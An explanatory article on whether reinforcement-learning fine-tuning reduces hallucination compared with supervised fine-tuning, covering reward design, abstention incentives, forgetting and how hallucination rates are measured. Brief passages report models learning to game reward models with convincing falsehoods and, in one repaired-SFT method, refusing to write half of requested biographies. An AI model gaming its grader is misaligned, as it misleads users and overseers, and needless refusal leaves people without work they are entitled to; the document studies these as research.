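# Testing whether reinforcement-learning fine-tuning reduces hallucination in language models, and how hardware limits the tests

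## What is the question, and which kinds of training does it compare?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it to answer questions and follow instructions. After both stages, models still state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which is called hallucination. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, it writes its own answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that score well. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about which of these two methods leaves a model hallucinating less, partly because people ask at least three versions of the question.

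One prompt can show how the training methods differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

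### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the source the model was given. The birthday answers are the first kind, false claims about the world made without a source document. A summary can hallucinate in the second way by adding something the article does not contain, even if the addition is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a true answer that is still a hallucination. A document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris.

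In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) call the first kind "factuality" and the second "faithfulness". The older labels "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" are less dependable because their meaning varies between papers. Alansari and Luqman define an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds something the source does not contain, while Bang and colleagues define it as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data.

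Bang and colleagues would also narrow the definition of hallucination to exclude false answers that agree with the model's training data. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 for the most recent Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. The distinction is practical, because new information corrects an outdated answer and abstention (admitting ignorance or declining to answer) does not. But applying their definition requires knowing what the training data contained, and for their own benchmark they have to assume that Wikipedia was included. The wider definition requires only checking the answer against the facts or the source, and it counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination.

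*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition of hallucination shapes what a benchmark measures, so it matters for reading any result. For example, RAGTruth's human annotators marked hallucinated words in answers written from retrieved documents, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can correctly recall a fact such as a birthday from memory.

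### What pretraining leaves behind

A pretrained model, or base model, continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may well follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer "Paris" instead.

False answers are already there at this stage. Text about people is full of birthdays, so the model learns that a date belongs in a certain place in the sentence. If the particular date is missing from the training text, no pattern exists from which to work it out. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, generating a valid output and classifying a given output as valid or not. The first is at least as hard as the second, in the following sense:

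$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the base model's outputs that are errors, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of "is it valid?" questions that the same model gets wrong when its probabilities are used as a classifier. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid outputs and plausible erroneous ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the text contains no errors.

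This result is about base models, for which the term $\delta$ is small. Later training can make $\delta$ large, and then the bound no longer limits how low the error rate can go. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. So the theorem does not rule out that fine-tuning could lower the error rate, and the dispute is about which kind of fine-tuning does.

### Copying an expert's answer

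In SFT an expert writes an answer to each prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer. The loss, which training makes as small as it can, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the expert's answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over them. $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model with those weights gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. (RL researchers call the model a "policy", hence the $\pi$.) This is the loss used in pretraining, as Lambert notes, except that developers usually mask the prompt so that the model learns only to produce the answer.

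Suppose the expert looked up the birthday, and the model initially spread its probability evenly over 365 days. The loss on this example is $\ln 365$, about 5.9. Once training has raised the probability of the right date to 90%, the loss is about 0.1. The formula has no term for whether the model could have known the date. If the expert had written "I don't know", training would have raised the probability of that answer instead, in the same way.

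### Scoring the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its signal from human preferences between answers. The classic recipe is that of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Next, hired labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the rankings trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Its loss works on pairs:

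$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a 2-point lead means that labelers are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time.

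A labeler ranking answers to the birthday prompt might see "3 July", "15 June", "1 January" and "I don't know". The reward model learns the labeler's ranking, whether or not the labeler knew the date. The rankings are also noisy, as the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

In the last step the SFT model samples answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training changes the weights so as to maximise

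$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of prompts alone, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the model in training generates the answers. The second half penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers of the model in training, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model gave "I don't know" a probability of 1% and the trained model gives it 50%, each such answer carries a penalty of $\beta \ln 50$, or about $3.9\beta$. Without the penalty, the model could start to produce kinds of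 text for which the reward model's scores mean little. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some continued pretraining, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to that version.

RL differs from SFT mainly in where $y$ comes from. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this by rewriting SFT as an unusual form of RL, in which the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ if the sampled answer matches the expert's and zero otherwise. If the model gave the expert's date a probability of 1/365, the reward for sampling that date would be 365. An ordinary reward model scores every answer and gives no such large bonus for matching one particular text.

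### How the update works, and where the score can come from

The objective leaves open how to change the weights. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO estimates for each sampled answer an "advantage" $A$, the amount by which it did better or worse than expected, and raises or lowers the answer's probability accordingly. To keep any single update small, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

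with $\rho$ the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The clip function holds $\rho$ within $\varepsilon$ of 1, so there is nothing to gain from pushing it further. The "expected" part comes from a critic, an extra model that predicts the reward, and the critic is typically as large as the model in training.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced partly to save memory, drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and measures each against the rest:

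$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ the size of the group, and std the standard deviation. Say the model gives eight birthdays, one of them right, and a right answer earns 1. The right one gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the prompt then contributes nothing except through the drift penalty. For a model guessing evenly among 365 days that happens about 98% of the time.

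PPO and GRPO are update rules that can work with any reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a post-training project at the Allen Institute for AI, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with an automatic check, and called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An answer that passes the check receives a fixed reward $\alpha$, and any other answer receives 0. On the birthday prompt, "15 June" would get the same 0 as "I don't know", unless the designer adds a separate score for abstaining. In adversarial-feedback tuning, the reward comes from a second model, which is trained at the same time to distinguish the first model's answers from an expert's.

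Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from ranked pairs, like RLHF, and skips most of the machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best possible solution of the RLHF objective can be written in terms of the model's own probabilities, which makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

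This is the reward model's pairwise loss, except that the score $s_\theta$ of an answer is now $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which needs only the probabilities the trained model and the reference model give that answer. If "I don't know" was preferred to "15 June", training makes "I don't know" more likely relative to "15 June" than it is under the reference model. The model generates no answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as free of RL, and Jiang and colleagues likewise reserve "RL" for methods in which the model learns from answers it generates during training. A finding about DPO is therefore evidence about training on preferences, and only indirectly about RL.

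### Three comparisons inside one question

"Does RL reduce hallucination?" leaves out the other half of the comparison. There are three obvious candidates for it.

| The RL model against… | What differs between them | What the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| the pretrained model | SFT, RL and all the data for both | Does the whole fine-tuning process lower the rate? |
| the SFT model it started from | the added RL stage | Does RL on top of SFT lower the rate? |
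| that SFT model after more SFT | the kind of extra training | Is RL a better use of further training than SFT? |

InstructGPT shows how far apart the answers can be. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only what the input contains, Ouyang and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 21% for InstructGPT against 41% for GPT-3. People often cite this as RLHF halving hallucination. But GPT-3 is the pretrained model, so the 20 points cover SFT and RLHF together. The labelers rated a model with SFT alone as well, and it hallucinated less than InstructGPT. The same RLHF model therefore looks like a large improvement or a step backwards, depending on its neighbour in the chart. (All of these figures concern unsupported claims about a supplied text. They say nothing about birthdays.)

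The third comparison is missing there, because no baseline gave the SFT model further SFT in place of RL. Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 passes over the data, and human ratings kept improving even though the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first pass. More SFT would therefore have produced a different model, and could also have changed its hallucination rate. The third comparison is the relevant one for a developer who has an SFT model and must choose between spending the remaining budget on RL or on more SFT, but it needs an extra training run that nobody would otherwise have a reason to do.

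Newer recipes make even the second comparison hard to define. Lambert describes how DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek began with SFT on more than 100,000 examples sampled from an earlier RL-trained model, followed by a long RL stage. It then ran SFT on about 800,000 examples, largely filtered from the RL model's own answers, before a final RL stage. "The SFT model it started from" could therefore mean the model from the first or second SFT stage, and both had already learned from the output of RL. Comparing the finished R1 with its base model answers only the first question. Answering the second requires running a hallucination test on each intermediate checkpoint.

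## Why might reinforcement learning lower hallucination, and why might it raise it?

The best-known reason to expect RL to beat SFT on such a test comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who gave it in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. The university also released the talk as an episode of its podcast Berkeley Talks, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Yoav Goldberg (2023), a natural language processing researcher, had long wondered why anyone would use RL when SFT worked so well. He found the core reason in Schulman's talk and wrote a note that month restating the argument at greater length.

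### Copying answers the model does not know

The Decoder reported Schulman's view that a pretrained model contains something like a graph of facts, and that fine-tuning teaches a function that reads from the graph and outputs text. For example, a training example might ask for the genre of Star Wars and give the answer "Sci-Fi". That fact is already in the graph, so the model learns only to look up what it knows and say it. Another example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer "Solo". If that film is missing from the graph, the model has nothing to look up, but training still raises the probability of "Solo".

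Goldberg describes two possible results. The model may memorise this one answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise, which is the aim of fine-tuning, and learn to produce a plausible film title whenever someone asks for one. The person writing the answers cannot avoid such examples, because nobody has a list of which facts the model has learned. Writing "I don't know" more often doesn't solve the problem either, since some of those answers will concern facts the model has learned and will train it to leave them out.

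Training a model on a stronger model's answers does not solve the problem. The well-known case at the time was Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. Schulman predicted that a small model trained this way would hallucinate more, because it would learn to answer as if it had the stronger model's knowledge.

Under RL the model writes the answer itself, so its score depends on what it can produce. Over many prompts, invented film titles score badly because most are wrong, and answers drawn from real knowledge score well. Schulman proposed keeping SFT and following it with RL. The SFT examples would include answers that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, so that the model learns these behaviours, and RL would then teach it when to use them. This can work only if the model has some internal sign of whether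 it knows an answer, and Schulman thought that models do, at least for simple questions.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. It doesn't cover summaries of a supplied text, so the InstructGPT figures on unsupported claims in summaries are not evidence for or against it. His claim that the argument "provably holds" is too strong, because the argument assumes that whoever picks the SFT answers doesn't know what the model knows, and a developer can change that.

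### When guessing pays

The recording of the talk by UC Berkeley EECS, the university's department of electrical engineering and computer science, has a chapter titled "When should you hedge". For a model in RL training, the answer depends on the reward. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's best answer is right. Answering beats abstaining when its expected reward is above zero:

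$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-c) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty $c$ | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above | Expected reward for a random birthday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, so always | +0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 |

If a model is guessing at random among 365 days, any wrong-answer penalty $c$ above 1/364 makes abstaining the better choice. The size of the penalty matters for facts the model has only partial information about. A model that is 60% sure of a date should give it when $c$ is 1 and abstain when $c$ is 3.

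The top row is the case that Kalai and colleagues analyse. They call a grader binary if it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Under such a grader the best response is never an abstention, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. A model that signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates will therefore score below an otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure. Since most popular benchmarks grade this way and developers compete on them, Kalai and colleagues expect overconfident guessing to survive fine-tuning. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, which is the same threshold written the other way round. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

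This argument about incentives was not tested with training runs. Santosh Vempala, presenting his work with Kalai and colleagues, called it "entirely theoretical". But it applies directly to RL whenever the reward is a binary grader, as in the plain version of Tulu 3's automatic checks. That kind of RL rewards guessing, so Schulman's argument gives no reason to expect it to reduce hallucinations.

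Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the theory by changing only the reward. They used PPO on Llama 2 7B, a small model that is now several generations old, with trivia questions and a multiple-choice exam that had a fifth option for abstaining. A correct answer scored 2 and a wrong one −3, while abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random pick among the four answers therefore scores $0.25\cdot 2 - 0.75\cdot 3 = -1.75$ on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the model penalized for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, and the other increasingly abstained. Wrong answers scored −3 in both versions, so a heavy penalty for them does not discourage guessing unless it is heavier than the penalty for abstaining.

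Even with a well-chosen reward, a model may not learn to abstain, because RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Under GRPO, if all eight answers in a group are wrong birthdays, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, whatever the penalty. With $c=1$ and one "I don't know" among the eight, that answer would receive an advantage of about +2.6 and the seven wrong dates about −0.4 each. But a model that gives "I don't know" a probability of 1% will include it in a group of eight only about 8% of the time. Goldberg noted this problem in 2023 and, like Schulman, suggested doing some SFT on abstentions first. He also warned that either method might then produce too many abstentions.

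With $c=0$, the same arithmetic discourages abstention. Suppose the eight samples contain one right date, one "I don't know" and six wrong dates. The abstention gets the same −0.4 as the wrong dates, so training makes abstention less common on the prompts where the model sometimes guesses right.

Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after RL. A model that maximises a binary reward should put all its probability on the most likely option, even one with only a 40% chance of being right. Its output probabilities then stop tracking its accuracy, but it may still represent internally how likely a guess is to be right. Worse calibration after RL therefore doesn't necessarily mean that RL has damaged this internal information, as is sometimes assumed.

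### A grader that misses falsehoods

In the discussion so far, the grader has known which answers are wrong, but Schulman did not claim this for RLHF. He said that RLHF relies on human approval, on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labelers may lack the information to check a claim. He also pointed out that a reward model trained on rankings is poor at measuring how much more correct one answer is than another.

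Extending the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the grader recognises every true answer but catches only a fraction $d$ of the false ones, and scores the rest as correct. Every answer then earns 1 except for a caught falsehood, which earns $-c$, or $1+c$ less. The expected reward for answering is $1-(1-p)\,d\,(1+c)$, and answering pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{d\,(1+c)}$$

If the grader catches every falsehood, this equals the old threshold, which is 75% for $c=3$. With the same penalty, a grader that catches half of all falsehoods lowers the threshold to 50%. A grader that catches only a quarter lowers it to zero, so the reward favours guessing on every question, and the penalty would have to rise to 15 to bring the threshold back to 75%. If the grader catches nothing, no penalty helps, because a confident falsehood always earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

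The formula is probably too favorable to RL, since it treats the grader's misses as random. Some falsehoods, such as specific and well-phrased ones, get past a grader more easily than others. Training makes these more common because they score higher, so the share of falsehoods that the grader catches can fall as training goes on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described RLHF's reward model in 2024 as "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to the kinds of response raters seem to like. He added that developers cannot run RLHF for very long, because the model soon learns to game the reward model.

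Reward models are themselves fine-tuned language models, so they have gaps in their knowledge too. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, varying only the examples outside the model's knowledge. When those examples were all correct answers, the reward model's predictions on unfamiliar questions drifted towards 1, and when they were all incorrect, towards 0. A reward model that drifts towards 1 has a $d$ near zero on unfamiliar questions, where the model in training is most likely to invent things.

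Kang and colleagues found that reward scores that are too high do more damage than scores that are too low. This makes sense because inflated scores teach the model to add false details, while low scores lead it to leave out true ones. They therefore built conservative reward models, which avoid overestimating the reward on unfamiliar inputs. In tests on writing biographies and plots of books and films, RL with a conservative reward model taught factual writing more reliably than either SFT or RL with an ordinary reward model.

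### Does SFT on unknown facts cause the damage?

Schulman's claim about SFT is open to direct testing, and Kang and colleagues came close to it. Their idea is that a model can rarely learn the individual answers to questions on things it knows nothing about, but it can still lower its loss on them by learning one good blind guess:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

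$\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. $P$ is a single distribution over answers that ignores the question, and $P_{\text{unf}}$ is the one with the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples. The model should fall back on $P_{\text{unf}}$ when it later meets an unfamiliar question. In one test, the correct answers to the unfamiliar exam questions in the training set were always B or C. On new questions it knew little about, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C.

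One experiment compared three SFT datasets on trivia questions. The first gave the true answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar, as Schulman would predict. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and its model abstained on unfamiliar questions. The third had just as many "I don't know" labels but assigned them regardless of familiarity, and its model abstained about equally often on all questions. SFT therefore taught the model when to abstain, which was supposed to require RL, and it worked because the "I don't know" labels were on the questions unfamiliar to the model.

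Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied a different harm, the loss of facts the model already had. They tested Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on simple questions built from Wikipedia, such as the capital of a country, and repeated each question with varied prompts. They counted a fact as known if the model consistently answered correctly, and as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts left out of training.

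Accuracy on the held-out facts first rose to 93%, as the model got used to the question format. Then, as it began to absorb the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out, there was no such fall, so the new facts did the damage and fine-tuning as such did not. They also tried self-distillation, which adds a second term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta_{\text{old}},\, \theta)$$

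$D$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of $\theta_{\text{old}}$, a frozen copy saved after one pass over the known facts. This term, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, is a Kullback–Leibler penalty closely related to the drift penalty in RLHF. With the penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many of the new facts as it did without the penalty.

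These were lists of bare facts, but Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Under ordinary SFT, held-out accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak and 2.6 points from its starting value. With self-distillation, it fell 1.7 points from its peak. This gives some support to Schulman's worry about Alpaca-style data, but the loss of existing facts is modest at this scale.

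### Interference or a copied habit?

The 15-point fall has at least two possible causes. In Schulman's account, the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, and this habit spreads. Kaplan and colleagues preferred the explanation that new facts overwrite old ones that the network stores in a similar form. To separate the two, they taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had name-like identifiers such as "Bergadena", spliced from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random ones such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets train the model to the same degree to state things it did not know, so if the habit of answering were the only cause, they should do equal damage.

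When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model about a million invented places with name-like identifiers, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points at every size they tried, even though the model had learned all of the new facts. They also made hybrids by swapping one or two pieces of each invented name for random ones. With 10,000 places in each set, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for fully random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the hybrids, and 10.3 for the most name-like.

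They explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory, in which each place has an internal representation $k$ (its key) and each country an output direction $u$. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country $y$ as an answer for Milan by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two directions agree. The second factor is large when the two names have similar representations, and then Milan gets pushed towards Greece as well. The account predicts which identifiers do more damage, though not how much.

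This is good evidence that interference happens, but weaker evidence against a copied habit, because a habit can also spread more readily to inputs that resemble the training examples. A model that learns to make up answers about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" probably won't do the same about Milan, though it is somewhat more likely to if the training strings look like city names. Kaplan and colleagues say only that the result is hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation, and that the possible causes can operate together.

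Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They found that new facts in the fine-tuning data corrupted old ones. Their definition excludes the case Schulman was talking about, in which a model invents a birthday for someone it has never heard of. Kang and colleagues tested unfamiliar questions and found that the model copied the type of answer in its training data. Both effects can occur in the same model, but self-distillation treats only the corruption and would not make a model admit that it does not know a birthday.

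### Does RL forget less?

If SFT does harm partly by making a model forget, RL could help by causing less forgetting, apart from any effect on abstention. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, training it separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and no drift penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and six older benchmarks. With RL, scores on the older benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved, whereas with SFT they fell, most sharply when the model was trained on mathematics.

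With both methods, models forgot more when their answers on the new task had moved further from the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This distance explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model runs. RL tends to move the model less because it samples from the model itself, so it only reweights answers that the model already gives with some probability. SFT pulls the model towards the expert's answers, even those the model was very unlikely to give.

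This fits well with Kaplan and colleagues' result. RL with a correctness reward can hardly teach a model a birthday it doesn't know, because nearly every group of guesses is entirely wrong and gives no training signal. The model would therefore mostly not learn the new facts that caused the interference. But nobody has shown this whole chain of cause and effect. Shenfeld and colleagues measured general ability, and only one of their six older benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests truthfulness. They did not measure how often the model invents an answer or abstains.

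Shenfeld and colleagues also found that RL was not necessary to limit forgetting. In a toy task, a small network had to label images of handwritten digits, giving any even label to an even digit and any odd label to an odd one. Many labelings were therefore correct, and the researchers could calculate which was closest to the original network's output. SFT on that labeling caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting earlier abilities. The answers a model is trained towards seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

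### What is left of the argument if SFT can be repaired?

A developer can therefore apply Schulman's diagnosis to the SFT data without changing the training method. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using 3,468 crowd-written conversations and the base model Qwen 3 4B. In the paper's own method, Recall Rewrite, another language model splits each expert answer into single claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if the answers to at least two questions support it and the answers to no more than two contradict it. A rewriting model then removes the unknown claims, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge remained after rewriting.

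Becker and colleagues then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last column includes only claims from answers that were not refusals.

| Answers used for SFT | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| the expert's, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| the base model's own, unchecked (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
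| the base model's own, checked against Wikipedia (Evidence Rewrite) | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| the expert's, minus claims the base model finds improbable (UNIT-cut) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| the expert's, minus claims the base model cannot recall (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but its model refused to write half of the biographies and made about half as many supported claims as the model with ordinary SFT. Unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, based on the counts and percentages in the table. Becker and colleagues describe this as mainly a more cautious way of responding. Most of the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary SFT model hallucinated, though on a second benchmark the Recall Rewrite model also refused some well-known subjects. Caution does not explain every gain, since the simpler UNIT-cut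 filter removed roughly a third of the unsupported claims with almost no loss of supported ones.

The FLAME row is evidence against one explanation of why RL might help, which is that the model trains on its own answers, and these can hardly contain knowledge it lacks. FLAME trains the model on its own answers without scoring them, and it did no better than training on the expert's answers. The model's own answers include fabrications, and training on them unchecked teaches it to keep fabricating. Evidence Rewrite adds a check and does better. Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as RL. By that standard, Evidence Rewrite is partly RL, because it does a single round of sampling and checking before training starts.

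These results contradict the claim that SFT must teach a model to make things up. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that training has to depend on what the particular model knows. Researchers built each of the repaired datasets by running the model to find this out. Kang and colleagues sampled twelve answers to each trivia question, and Recall Rewrite samples ten for every claim and needs a stronger model to judge them. The resulting data fit one base model, so Becker and colleagues had to build a separate set for OLMo 3 7B, the other model they tested. RL collects the same information throughout training, so it stays current as the model changes. RL can also directly lower the probability of a particular falsehood, whereas SFT only raises the probability of the answers in its dataset.

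Only experiments can show how much these advantages matter, but comparing RL with ordinary SFT is not enough. A developer who can check answers well enough to reward them can also use those checks to decide which SFT examples should say "I don't know". If only the RL training uses the checks, a lower hallucination rate may come from the checks, and SFT with the same checks might have achieved it too.

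## How is a hallucination rate measured?

To compare two models, researchers give both the same prompts and have a grader, now usually another language model, decide which answers or claims are false. The hallucination rate is the number of false ones divided by some total. Benchmarks use different totals, so a rate of 30% on one cannot be compared with 30% on another. Even within one benchmark, changing the total can change which model looks better.

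### Short questions with one right answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of short factual questions, each with one reference answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a prompted ChatGPT model grades the tested model's answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted" by comparing it with the reference answer. If the question asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, "15 June" would be "incorrect" and "I don't know" would be "not attempted".

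Such answers are the easiest to grade, because the grader only has to compare two short texts. But the reference answers can be wrong. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty, mostly because a question is ambiguous or websites give conflicting answers.

On OpenAI's web page about their paper, Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA to compare two small reasoning models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists the second as the successor to the first. The older model answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which part of the training made the newer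 one more cautious.

### Wrong answers out of what?

Suppose model A and model B each answer 100 questions. The table gives their results under three denominators, followed by the two OpenAI models.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |
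| Model B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |

The newer OpenAI model has the lowest hallucination rate whichever denominator is used. The ranking of A and B depends on the denominator. B has the lower rate when errors are divided by all questions or by questions not answered correctly, but the higher rate when they are divided by attempted questions.

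The share of all questions answered wrongly shows how often a user should expect a falsehood. The share of attempted answers that are wrong shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. The share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly shows whether the model tends to guess or admit ignorance when it fails to find the right answer.

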